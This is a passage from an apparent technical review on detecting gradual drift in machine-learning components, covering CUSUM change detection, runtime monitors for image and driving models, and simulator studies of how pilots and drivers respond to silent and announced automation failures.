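The water works does have labels, from its daily laboratory samples. In the earlier example, which left out noise, the gap between sample and display reached the limit of 0.1 mg/L on day 5. If the gap normally scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, it will exceed 0.1 by chance about once every 44 days. Raising the limit would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. A fixed limit also wastes information, because each day's check uses only that day's gap. Ten gaps of 0.06 in a row are better evidence of drift than a single gap of 0.1, but they don't trigger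 the alarm.

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up the evidence from successive readings. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the general procedure.

1. Express each reading x as a number of standard deviations from its usual average, and choose the size of shift to look for, d.
2. Give each reading a score, the logarithm of how much likelier it is after the shift than before. This works out as d × x − d²/2.
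3. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would go negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold b.

With d = 1, the score is x − 0.5. Readings of 0.3, −0.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.6 give running totals of 0, 0, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.2. Before a shift, the average score is −d²/2, so the total keeps dropping back to zero. After a shift of d, the average is +d²/2, so the total climbs. Without the reset to zero, a long period before a shift could build up a large negative total that later evidence would have to cancel.

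The quantity d²/2 is the information per sample, and it gives a simple law for the delay:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / (d²/2).

If one false alarm per 1,000 samples is acceptable, the logarithm is 6.9. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 6.9/0.5 = 14 samples, and detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 6.9/0.03125 = 220. Halving the shift quadruples the delay, but making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles it.

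This first-order law is accurate when false alarms are very rare. A closer approximation treats the running total as a continuous random motion. With I = d²/2, the average time between false alarms is (e^b − b − 1)/I and the delay is (b + e^(−b) − 1)/I. Solving the first equation for b and substituting it into the second gives noticeably shorter delays than the first-order law for small shifts.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Delay by the first-order law (samples) | Delay by the closer approximation (samples) |
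|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 220 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 1,380 | 240 |

Small shifts take far longer to detect than large ones. In one simulated run by Xie and colleagues, the average moves by 0.1 standard deviations at sample 500, too little to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 samples later, which was lucky. With a threshold of 1, it gave a false alarm at sample 112. They point out that 60 samples is two months for daily readings and one second for a sensor that reports 60 times a second.

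A better algorithm won't shorten the detection delay much. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) recounts Moustakides's proof that no test has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM at the same rate of false alarms. The proof assumes independent readings and known distributions before and after the shift, and real plants rarely meet either condition. Readings taken a second apart usually share the same disturbances, so sampling every second gives much less than 3,600 times the information of sampling every hour.

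### Steps and ramps

The law describes a step, in which the whole shift arrives at once. Drift is closer to a ramp, and under a ramp the early readings carry almost no information. Liang and colleagues show that the delay is then roughly the time it takes for the accumulated information to reach the same logarithm. If the average moves by a standard deviations per sample, the information after n samples is about a²n³/6, which gives

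n ≈ (6 × ln(average time between false alarms) / a²)^(1/3).

At the water works the estimator drifts by 0.02 mg/L a day. With a scatter of 0.05 mg/L, a is 0.4, and the formula gives a detection delay of a little over six days at one false alarm per 1,000 days. The fixed limit of 0.1 mg/L detects the drift about as fast, but gives a false alarm about every six weeks. If the laboratory measurements were four times as noisy, with a scatter of 0.2 mg/L, the delay would be 16 days, and the true chlorine level would have fallen to about 0.68 mg/L by then.

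Halving the slope of a ramp lengthens the detection delay by only about 60%, while halving the size of a step quadruples it. Slower drift takes longer to detect, but the error is smaller when it is detected. With a slope of a = 0.01 standard deviations per sample, the test needs about 75 samples, by which time the shift has reached 0.75 standard deviations. With a = 0.001, it needs about 350 samples, and the shift has reached 0.35 standard deviations.

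These figures assume that the test is tuned to the ramp's actual slope. When the slope is unknown, Liang and colleagues try a range of slopes on a window of recent readings and use whichever fits best, which takes more computing than the running total. Their examples grow exponentially, like infections early in an epidemic wave, so they become obvious sooner than a straight ramp would.

Monitors commonly compare each new reading with recent ones so that the baseline keeps up with the seasons, but this hides how far a ramp has gone. If the water works compared each day's gap with the average gap over the previous week, the difference would settle at around 0.08 mg/L, however far the estimator had drifted. Noise would push the difference past a limit of 0.1 mg/L on about a third of days, but this would be no more likely on day 40, when the true level had fallen to 0.2 mg/L, than on day 10.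 The baseline therefore has to come from a time when somebody had checked that the estimator was right.

### What tests on images found

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance how their distribution will change. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) was an early systematic comparison of detectors for such data, published when machine-learning systems rarely checked their inputs for shifts. The detectors reduced each image to a few numbers, then tested whether a batch of altered images differed from a batch of ordinary ones. Most of the images came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The alterations included added noise, rotation, zooming, removal of some images of one class, and tiny changes designed to fool the classifier.

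The best method overall represented each input by the classifier's own output scores. At a 5% significance level, it detected shifts at the following rates.

| Strength of shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The percentages depend on which alterations the researchers included, but the pattern agrees with the delay law in that small shifts take many times more data to detect than large ones. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 10,000 in under six minutes, but successive frames are almost identical, so they provide far less information than 10,000 separate images. Rabanser and colleagues left such streams for future work.

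Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one test, the ordinary batch showed objects photographed from one side and the new batch showed the same objects from the other side. The detector correctly flagged the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The detector also flagged the standard split of MNIST into training and test digits, which was generally assumed to be random, because people had drawn the sixes slightly differently in the two sets.

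To find out whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images, the ones that looked least like the old images. That is encouraging for a plant that can send a few samples to a laboratory.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports similar results for a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and for artificial shifts. Tracking a model's performance was a poor way to notice that the X-rays had changed, and how well the change could be detected depended heavily on the number of images and the features of the patients. A hospital that wants to track both model performance and changes in its X-rays needs a separate monitor for each.

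### A runway detector and three monitors

The opposite error, in which performance falls but the monitor's output hardly changes, occurred in a test of a system meant to help aircraft land. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small neural network to find the runway in synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways absent from its training data. It got the runway's position wrong in 20% of the images by their strict standard.

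The aircraft's image-detection network had three monitors. An operating-domain monitor used position and attitude data to check that the aircraft was within the normal approach path. An input monitor checked that each image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges were within the range of the training images. A model-behaviour monitor checked whether values inside the network resembled those that accompanied correct detections in training.

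Each monitor alone caught between a fifth and a quarter of the errors. Together they caught 48%, so they were largely catching different errors. But they also rejected many images that the network had read correctly. These false alarms made up 31% of all images and about three-quarters of all rejections. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still take the system out of service too often for safety-critical use.

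They then degraded the images and left the position data alone, which made the operating-domain monitor useless. The other two responded very differently.

| Images | Network wrong | Input monitor rejects | Model-behaviour monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undegraded | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 14% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 17% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 13% |

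Fog changed the look of the images a lot but the network's accuracy only a little, so most of the input monitor's rejections were unnecessary. With medium frosted blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, errors nearly doubled, but the input monitor rejected the same share of images as before, so anyone watching only its rejection rate would have missed the change. Presumably the blur left all four image properties within their usual range.

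The model-behaviour monitor did badly under heavy noise, when errors rose fourfold but its rejection rate barely changed. Like a confidence score, it relies on evidence from inside the network, so whatever corrupts the network's answers can corrupt that evidence too.

### Driving models that can check themselves

Some learned components get their labels automatically from later measurements. A self-driving car, for example, predicts where nearby vehicles will be in a few seconds and can then measure where they went. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran CUSUM on the errors in such predictions, using recorded traffic from city streets and highways.

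They found that errors came in two modes, low in simple traffic and high in complicated traffic. A single threshold would either raise too many false alarms in the city or detect shifts too slowly on the highway, so their version of CUSUM compares each error with the mode it probably belongs to. In simulated sequences that switched between the modes at random but tended to stay in each for a while, ordinary CUSUM took 18.7 time steps to detect a shift and the new version took 11.2. The new version also ran about 2,200 steps between false alarms, compared with 1,200 for ordinary CUSUM.

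As the theory predicts, the detector caught the shift sooner when it had the exact distribution of errors that would follow. The delay was 8.2 steps with that information and 12.4 steps without it. The false-alarm rate stayed close to 0.035 in both cases. By Guo and Su's definition, that is about one false alarm every 29 steps, which would be far too many for a driver or a passenger.

Guo and Su made their shifts by altering recorded trajectories from a chosen moment onwards, within the limits of what vehicles can physically do. On the highway data, this sudden change raised prediction errors by about 30%. The test did not include a camera slowly losing focus, which would be harder to detect, partly because a car with wrong estimates of other vehicles' positions may use those same estimates to score its predictions.

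### Working with few labels or none

Other researchers try to work around the shortage of labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) addresses the false alarms that ordinary shift detectors raise when a shift is harmless. Its method, D3M, tracks disagreement between models on the new data instead of measuring the shift itself. Models that agree on familiar inputs should tend to disagree on inputs where the training data do not settle the answer. Under certain assumptions about how the data change, D3M provably detects harmful shifts and resists flagging harmless ones. Without those assumptions, the hard limit on label-free detection applies. Models that share the same blind spot will also agree while all of them are wrong.

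*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a small set of labelled inputs to correct an error rate estimated from many unlabelled ones. Suppose the error rate estimated from a model's own scores is 3% on 10,000 unlabelled inputs. On 100 labelled inputs, the estimate is also 3%, but the true error rate is 9%. The estimate is therefore 6 percentage points too low, and adding those points to the estimate for the unlabelled inputs gives 9%. This correction removes the bias, while using so many unlabelled inputs reduces the noise. Methods that use no labels have to assume that the model is well calibrated, which is the property most in doubt after a shift.

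For a waterworks or a factory, the second approach looks more promising because a laboratory sample or manual measurement costs little compared with the harm it can prevent. Taking one more sample a day protects a plant from silent drift better than a more elaborate analysis of the estimator's outputs would.

### Rules that a monitor can check

A different approach is to write down what a learned component must always do and check that it does. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proposes a framework for this called FAME. Engineers write each safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how measured quantities behave over time, and software turns the rule into a small monitor that runs alongside the component. When the component breaks a rule, the monitor can trigger a fallback and report which rule was broken and by how much.

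Yang and Wang tested one rule on one neural network, the object detector YOLOv4, in the driving simulator CARLA. The rule required the network to detect anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs without indicating a problem itself, and the monitor caught 29 of them. In one, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the output for 12 frames in a row.

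The 93.5% detection rate is based on only 31 failures, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. More importantly, Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the network broke the same requirement that the monitor was built to check. The rate is therefore little evidence of how well the monitor detects failures that break no requirement. They also counted some doubtful cases as failures. In one run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and confidence dipped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but the network never lost track of the person.

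In both misses, the network labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so it didn't cover these cases. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. This rule works in a simulator, which has the true label for every object. A car on a real street doesn't have those labels and would need a second sensor to supply them.

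The monitor gave no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, so Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate is probably below 3.6% of runs. For a car that makes 1,000 trips a year, that upper bound allows 36 false alarms a year. Yang and Wang did not measure detection delay or test gradual drift. A network whose confidence slowly fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would satisfy the rule throughout. But the monitor also computes how far the component is from breaking the rule, and a CUSUM test on that margin might detect the decline much earlier.

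Yang and Wang acknowledge most of this. They limit their claims to one simulated domain and write that the framework is only as good as its specifications. They show that checking a precise rule takes less than 0.1% of the processor time the network uses, and that it can reveal some failures that would go unnoticed from the network's outputs alone.

### From the test bench to the control loop

The researchers chose the shifts in all of these tests except the one with COVID-19. This is reasonable because, as Guo and Su note, natural drift has no clear starting point, so nobody can say exactly how late an alarm was. But a detector that does well on added noise and fog may do badly on the slow yellowing of a lens cover, and these tests would not reveal that.

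A shift detector can do well on the usual score, the area under the curve (AUROC), and still miss most shifted cases when few false alarms are allowed. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) reports AUROC for a driving shift detector tested on cities and weather that were absent from the training data, such as Tel Aviv and snow. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen shifted case a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only 22% of shifted cases when the threshold allows one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary cases. AUROC also leaves out time, so it doesn't show whether the alarm would come before the harm.

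Most of the tests also replay recorded or generated data, so they leave out the effect that the model's mistakes would have on later data in a working system. This feedback hides the drift at the water works, but it might reveal the error in an aircraft. If a wrong runway position steered the plane off its approach, the operating-domain monitor could detect that from the position data, even though it was useless on the degraded images. Only a closed-loop test can show whether feedback helps or hurts detection in a particular system.

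The experiments did not include an operator and measured only the time until the software raised a flag. At a plant, the chlorine keeps falling until someone has read the message, believed it and recalibrated the estimator.

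## Experiments with operators facing silent and announced failures

Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how people respond to automation failures, mostly by putting pilots, drivers or students in a simulator and making the automation fail with or without a warning.

One hypothesis in this work is that people handle failures better when the system shows them what is going wrong. A competing hypothesis is that reliable automation should work unseen, because every message takes attention away from the main job. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, points out that both camps call their goal "transparency". Human-factors researchers use the word to mean that operators can see and understand the automation's goals, workings and performance, while designers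 of remote controls and computer networks use it to mean that users can focus on the task without noticing the technology.

Electronic stability control is a good example of automation that works unseen. It corrects a car's loss of grip during braking and steering without involving the driver, and Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year. They see little reason to explain how it works to someone in the middle of a skid. They contrast it with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left a flight-control function out of the pilots' manual.

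The case for quiet automation rests on the assumption that it frees attention, which is uncertain. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reviews studies of cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises. Some researchers found that drivers' workload fell, while others found no difference from ordinary driving.

### Pilots and failing autopilots

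The oldest experiments concern autopilots. Gawron reviews them for MITRE, an American research organization, in *Is Something Wrong?* (2019). In a 1968 experiment, Vreuls and colleagues had pilots fly final approaches in a simulator while the autopilot failed in different ways. In a "passive" failure, it stopped controlling the plane. In a "soft-over" failure, it pushed the plane off course at a quarter of a degree per second.

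The pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures (18%), in which the autopilot suddenly stopped working, but only 5 of 216 soft-over failures (2%), in which it slowly pushed the plane in the wrong direction. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice a passive failure and 7.2 seconds to notice a soft-over one. Presumably a plane whose autopilot has just stopped flies on much as before until it needs a correction, whereas a push shows up on the instruments. The passive failures were fail-silent in the engineering sense, since the autopilot gave no wrong output, but they were far from conspicuous.

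A caution light reduced the number of failures that pilots missed, which is early evidence for announcing failures. But pilots who noticed a failure did not always respond correctly. Some blamed the wrong axis of control, some disconnected the wrong axis, and some switched off the whole autopilot when only part of it had failed.

Beringer and Harris (1997) compared faster and slower failures more directly, with 24 pilots in a simulator. Gawron gives the range of times the pilots took to recognize or respond to each failure.

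| Failure | Time to first response or recognition (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Runaway roll, 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| Runaway pitch down | 3.6 to 15.8 |
| Slow pitch change, 0.2 degrees per second | 0.3 to 73.7 |
| Slow drift of the attitude indicator | 12.7 to 263 |

The 0.3 seconds was probably a coincidence, since the plane would have pitched by less than a tenth of a degree in that time. Otherwise, pilots took longer to notice slow failures, and the times varied far more from pilot to pilot. Of these failures, the attitude indicator's is most like the chlorine estimator's, because the instrument itself, which shows whether the plane is level, was drifting. At least one pilot took more than four minutes to notice the drift.

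Together, the two experiments suggest that how quickly a failure develops matters less than how much of it is apparent to the pilot. Engineers who classify failures as abrupt or gradual could easily put the dead autopilot in the wrong group.

Researchers also disagreed about whether automation makes people better or worse at noticing failures. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility, with the autopilot controlling all, some or none of the axes. The only failures that went unnoticed were on an axis the pilot was flying by hand. This favours quiet automation, since pilots with less to do had more attention for the instruments.

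Over five years of experiments at the University of Illinois, Kessel and Wickens found that people caught failures sooner and more accurately when they tracked a moving target with a joystick than when they watched a machine track it. Removing the joystick's resistance made no difference, although Kessel and Wickens had suspected that people felt the failures through the stick.

Rouse (1981) offered an explanation that fits both results. Controlling a system by hand helps people notice a failure if the work provides clues and leaves enough attention to use them. A simple tracking task leaves plenty of attention, while a blind landing in gusty wind leaves very little. By this reasoning, quiet automation should help most in busy jobs. Hiding the automation from an operator on a calm night shift at a water works would gain little, because that operator already has attention to spare.

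### Complacency and the first failure

People who have watched a machine work well tend to check it less, which psychologists call complacency. In a typical experiment, participants steer a cursor and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system monitors the engines. Gawron summarizes one such study, which Parasuraman and colleagues described in 1996. Participants detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves but less than 40% when they supervised the automation. Experienced pilots also did poorly, detecting less than 60%.

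In another of these experiments, people caught fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. More reliable automation can still let fewer faults through overall. Suppose one system misses 10% of faults and its operators catch 70% of those misses, so 3% of faults get through. If a better system misses 1% and its operators catch only 30% of those misses, 0.7% get through. The second system's operators are a weaker backup, though, so a safety case that assumed they would still catch 70% of misses would underestimate the risk.

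Steady reliability seems to dull people's attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people were better at catching automation failures when the automation's reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* (Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar advantage in response time. This makes drift harder to catch, because a component has usually given its operators months of steady, correct readings before it starts to drift.

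An alarm does not eliminate complacency, because people can also be complacent about checking the information that comes with it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, a warning light came on and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis, which participants could check by clicking on the relevant readings, usually two to four.

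In two earlier experiments with this kind of task, all participants knew that something had failed, but the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. In one experiment 21% of participants followed it and repaired the wrong thing, and in the other 75% did. Most of them had not checked the readings properly. Participants who had never experienced a failure of the aid were the most likely to skip the check.

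In their 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues compared three aids with no aid in a study of 56 engineering students. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the repair once the student agreed. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but complacency appeared with all three. Students had trouble returning to manual control only with the most automated aid. Some students who followed bad advice had looked at the readings that contradicted it, but had discounted them or not taken them in.

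In a second experiment, one failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. A simple remedy may be to let trainees experience a failure before they meet one at work. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), in a study that Gawron also describes, found another remedy when they gave 30 maritime students one of two diagnostic systems that offered the same advice. Students who had to enter readings themselves took fewer wrong actions than those who received a finished diagnosis.

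Studies disagree about whether more automation always makes failures harder to handle. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found that it does in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, later reported no such effect in complex work settings. The disagreement matters because most evidence for complacency comes from simple laboratory tasks.

### Drivers facing silent failures

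In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) tested how the speed of a silent failure affects the driver's response. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car going round a bend at 18 miles per hour. Partway through each 15-second trial, the steering went slightly wrong and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

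Mole and colleagues described each failure by T, the number of seconds before the car would leave the road if nobody acted. On average, the time still left when drivers took over was

margin = 0.33 + 0.36T.

Each extra second that the failure allowed therefore added 0.36 seconds to the safety margin, since drivers reacted 0.64 seconds later. The formula gives the following averages for the four failures that drivers repeated most often.

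| Time until the car would leave the road (seconds) | Time taken to respond (seconds) | Margin left (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 9.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

Drivers took longer to catch slow failures but had more room for error. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up small visual errors until the total is large enough to act on, much as a CUSUM test adds up evidence. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (2019) tests similar models on failures of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. According to Mole and colleagues' summary of the results, drivers braked later than in ordinary driving, and later still when the failure was less urgent. This behaviour fits a model in which drivers expect the cruise control to brake, so they ignore the part of the closing distance they expect it to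 handle.

Extending Mole and colleagues' formula from seconds to days would be wrong, because their drivers had an independent reference throughout: they could see the road edge getting closer. The water works operator has only a display that the faulty estimator keeps at 1.0.

The Leeds drivers left the road in only nine trials (0.25%). When they also had to listen for target letters in a stream of spoken letters, their margin shrank by about 0.1 seconds and their first steering correction was about 12% weaker. Even small delays matter when time is short. For a failure that would take the car off the road in 2 seconds, Mole and colleagues predict that drivers would respond too late 1.3% of the time without the listening task and 4.4% of the time with it.

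These are best-case figures. Earlier research suggests that drivers who have never had to take over respond about a second later than those who have. With one second added to every response, Mole and colleagues predict that the car would leave its lane in over 75% of failures, both on a typical rural bend and on a typical motorway bend where the car stops turning and goes straight on.

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, tested 30 ordinary drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour. The non-driving-related task (NDRT) was finding upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen. Each driver went through six failures with the task and six without it. In each failure, the automation switched itself off and turned the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees, an angle the team chose because it was hard to notice.

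All the drivers eventually caught every failure, but with the arrows task they took longer to take over and strayed out of their lane more often. Mole and colleagues report that drivers also reacted later, and less consistently, on straight roads than on curves, where the car left its lane sooner.

A dashboard symbol changed when the automation switched off, so the failures were not completely silent. Mole and colleagues argue that such a visual alert is effectively silent whenever the driver is looking elsewhere. A driver busy with the arrows would have missed the failure even though the car displayed it.

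### The same failure with and without an alert

Neither Leeds study included an audible warning, so they can't show how much one would have helped. *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) tested a warning with 64 drivers aged 19 to 65. Each driver rode in a simulated convoy of three vehicles at 65 miles per hour, one second behind the vehicle in front. After five miles, either the lead vehicle braked or the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stalled car. One group received a sound and a visual message when this happened, while the other received nothing.

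The alert had no statistically significant effect on how soon drivers responded or how close they came to a collision. The urgency of the situation had a large effect on both. Median response times were longer without the alert in every scenario, but the differences could have been due to chance.

Alerts may still be useful despite this result. McDonald and colleagues had told the drivers to stay focused and keep their hands on the wheel, and they describe the result as a best case for silent failures. The alert also came at the moment of the event, when an attentive driver could already see the danger. More seriously, they excluded the 11 of 256 drives that ended in a crash and did not report how many of those had included an alert. If most of those crashes happened in the silent group, the exclusion removed the cases in which an alert might have mattered most.

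In a smaller University of Toronto study with a clearer result, 19 drivers aged 25 to 30 used lane keeping and adaptive cruise control while free to work on another task (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2020, in *Automated Vehicles*). Each driver experienced two kinds of lane-keeping failure, with and without an alert. In the predictable failure, the car veered into a right-turn lane, which drivers could anticipate from the road and what they knew of the system's limits. In the unpredictable failure, the car veered off the road.

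Drivers took control 0.81 seconds sooner in the drives with an alert, and the improvement was significant for both kinds of failure. At 50 miles per hour, the speed limit in the simulation, a car travels about 18 metres in that time. The alert also made drivers watch the road more and the other task less, but only when the failure was unpredictable.

Differences in design could explain why the two studies' results differ. The Toronto drivers could look away, while the Texas drivers had instructions not to, and an alert helps more when someone isn't watching. The Toronto team also compared each driver with themselves, which removes the differences between fast and slow people and makes a small effect easier to detect. McDonald and colleagues' own review of 83 takeover experiments found that alerts generally shorten response times, but there was too little evidence to say whether they improve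 braking.

Knowing a system's limits can partly replace an alert. When the Toronto drivers got no alert, they watched the road more and took over sooner if they could anticipate the failure. But many drivers don't know the limits. In a related survey by DeGuzman and Donmez, 59% of people who owned a car with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping thought that lane keeping works with glare towards the driver.

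Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, a thesis from the same laboratory, tested an alert that came six seconds before each failure, including the unpredictable ones. A simulator can do this because the experimenter knows about the failures in advance. A car cannot give six seconds' notice of a fault it cannot detect, and DeGuzman and Donmez acknowledge that an alert may not always be possible.

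### Showing how the automation works

Alerts announce particular events, but other researchers have tested whether operators do better when they can follow the automation's goals and reasoning all the time. The most ambitious programme, from the American military, studied people supervising robots and automated decision aids. Its model defines several cumulative levels of information and predicts that people will perform better as they receive more levels.

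Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the results and were not impressed.

| Outcome | Effect of showing more |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Improved in some experiments but did not follow the predicted pattern in others |
| Workload | Mostly no significant change, with large effects on only some measures in one experiment |
| Trust | Sometimes a convincing increase, sometimes limited to part of the data |
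| Awareness of the situation | Small improvements in one experiment, no effect in another, nothing reported in three more |

The displays differed so much between experiments, even when researchers from the same laboratory designed them, that it is hard to say what the programme tested. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a control group that did not see the extra information. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to guide the design of nuclear control rooms. The workload results were also weak. They give little sign that the extra information was a burden, so they offer little support for leaving it out.

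Skraaning and Jamieson found that transparency improved performance in a Norwegian nuclear control-room simulator, but in a 2009 experiment there, the extra information overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. Skraaning and colleagues now suggest "translucent" automation, which would give operators a simplified account when they need one. They had found no fully developed method for designing it, and no tests of one.

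Transparency might not reveal drift. A display at the water works could accurately explain each of the controller's decisions without showing that the dose had been falling for weeks.

### Displays of reliability and uncertainty

A display can also show how likely the automation is to cope with the current situation. In principle, this suits gradual failures better than an alert does, because the reading can fall slowly and people can adjust how closely they watch the automation.

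Some results are encouraging. Faltaous and colleagues describe an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers switched to manual control faster with a varying display of this kind than without one. Hopkins compared a continuous reliability display with a takeover alert and with no display, and found that both the display and the alert helped drivers take over. When failures were predictable, drivers appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the reliability display than with the alert. This makes sense because a falling reading gives drivers a reason to look for the cause, which they can find on the road when the failure is predictable.

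In Faltaous and colleagues' own experiment, 20 people sat in a simulated self-driving car that overtook slower vehicles. They worked on a memory task while a strip of lights above the tablet changed between red and green. In the main test periods, the car made the wrong decision in 3 of every 10 encounters. The lights stayed in either the reddish or the greenish part of the range, whatever the car was about to do.

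All 20 participants said afterwards that a self-driving car should show how reliable it is. But most said they had trusted the car more when the lights were reddish, which was meant to signal lower reliability. Perhaps they thought a car that showed its limits was more honest, or the warning made them feel better prepared. Faltaous and colleagues asked for opinions and didn't measure driving, so their study doesn't show whether the extra trust made people less careful.

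The unconnected lights also resemble a real problem. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) describes uncertainty as the automation's reliability or its confidence in handling the current situation. Those are different quantities, and a display based on a learned component's own confidence may stay green throughout a drift. Operators who have learned to relax when the light is green would be worse off than operators with no display.

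### What short sessions with frequent failures can show

The participants in these experiments met failures far more often than real operators would. Mole and colleagues included a failure in every 15-second trial, and Louw and colleagues produced one every one to three minutes, whereas a car owner may go months between failures and a plant operator may go years. Louw and colleagues had also told their drivers that the automation would fail.

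Repeating failures gives precise averages, but each person has only one first failure. Mole and colleagues recorded 192 trials from each of 20 people, and those almost 4,000 trials contain only 20 first encounters. Even if all 20 people had caught their first failure, the true rate of missing it could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). To show that fewer than 1% of drivers miss their first failure, researchers would need to test about 300 drivers and observe no misses.

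The frequent failures probably also distort the value of alerts, in both directions. People who expect a failure are already watching for it, so an alert adds less than it would after months of trouble-free driving. But nearly every alert in these driving experiments was genuine, so participants had no reason to start ignoring them.

Short sessions leave out much of the boredom of long monitoring. Louw and colleagues' drives lasted about 12 minutes each and the Toronto drives about 6, well short of the half hour after which Bainbridge expected vigilance to fail. Many participants were also young or students, though this limitation applies less to the pilots in Gawron's review and to McDonald and colleagues' drivers, whose average age was 41.

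Simulators can also slow people's responses. Mole and colleagues note that their drivers could not feel the car move or hear its engine, either of which might have revealed the failure sooner. For these reasons, the differences between conditions are more believable than the exact response times.

The automation in the driving studies was mostly scripted. Mole and colleagues, for example, replayed a recording of a skilled human driver and added a steering error. Real learned components fail in patterns, perhaps in low sun or at a particular kind of junction, and people who use them every day may learn to recognize those patterns. The Toronto study's predictable failure comes closest to this, but its drivers had only four short drives to learn it.

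The biggest gap is that none of these driving experiments compared an alert with an automatic safe response to the same failure. The Leeds drivers needed about 1.1 seconds to respond to the most urgent of the repeated failures, even though they knew one was coming, whereas the guard on Nesti and colleagues' rover triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. When a failure unfolds this fast and a machine can detect it, the automatic response is clearly faster. But stopping a car on a motorway creates its own dangers, and a driver who sees the car stop for no apparent reason may override it. Researchers could measure this by giving one group of drivers an alert, another an automatic stop and a third an automatic stop with an explanation.

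## What false and excessive warnings do to operators

Nearly every alert in the driving experiments was genuine, but many of the alarms that operators hear at work are false or need no response. This leads to the main objection to fail-conspicuous design, that each warning engineers add makes people less likely to heed the others. A monitor that reveals one hidden fault could lead operators to miss several that were already visible.

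### Why most warnings of a rare fault are false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of real faults and wrongly flags 5% of healthy checks, and that a real fault is present in 1 check out of 1,000. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, of which the monitor flags 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy checks. The share of warnings that are true is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%,

or about one in 54. Researchers call this share the positive predictive value.

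Catching every fault would raise the share of warnings that are true to only 2.0%. To make half the warnings true, engineers would have to cut false warnings from 1 in 20 healthy checks to about 1 in 1,000. That share also depends heavily on how common faults are.

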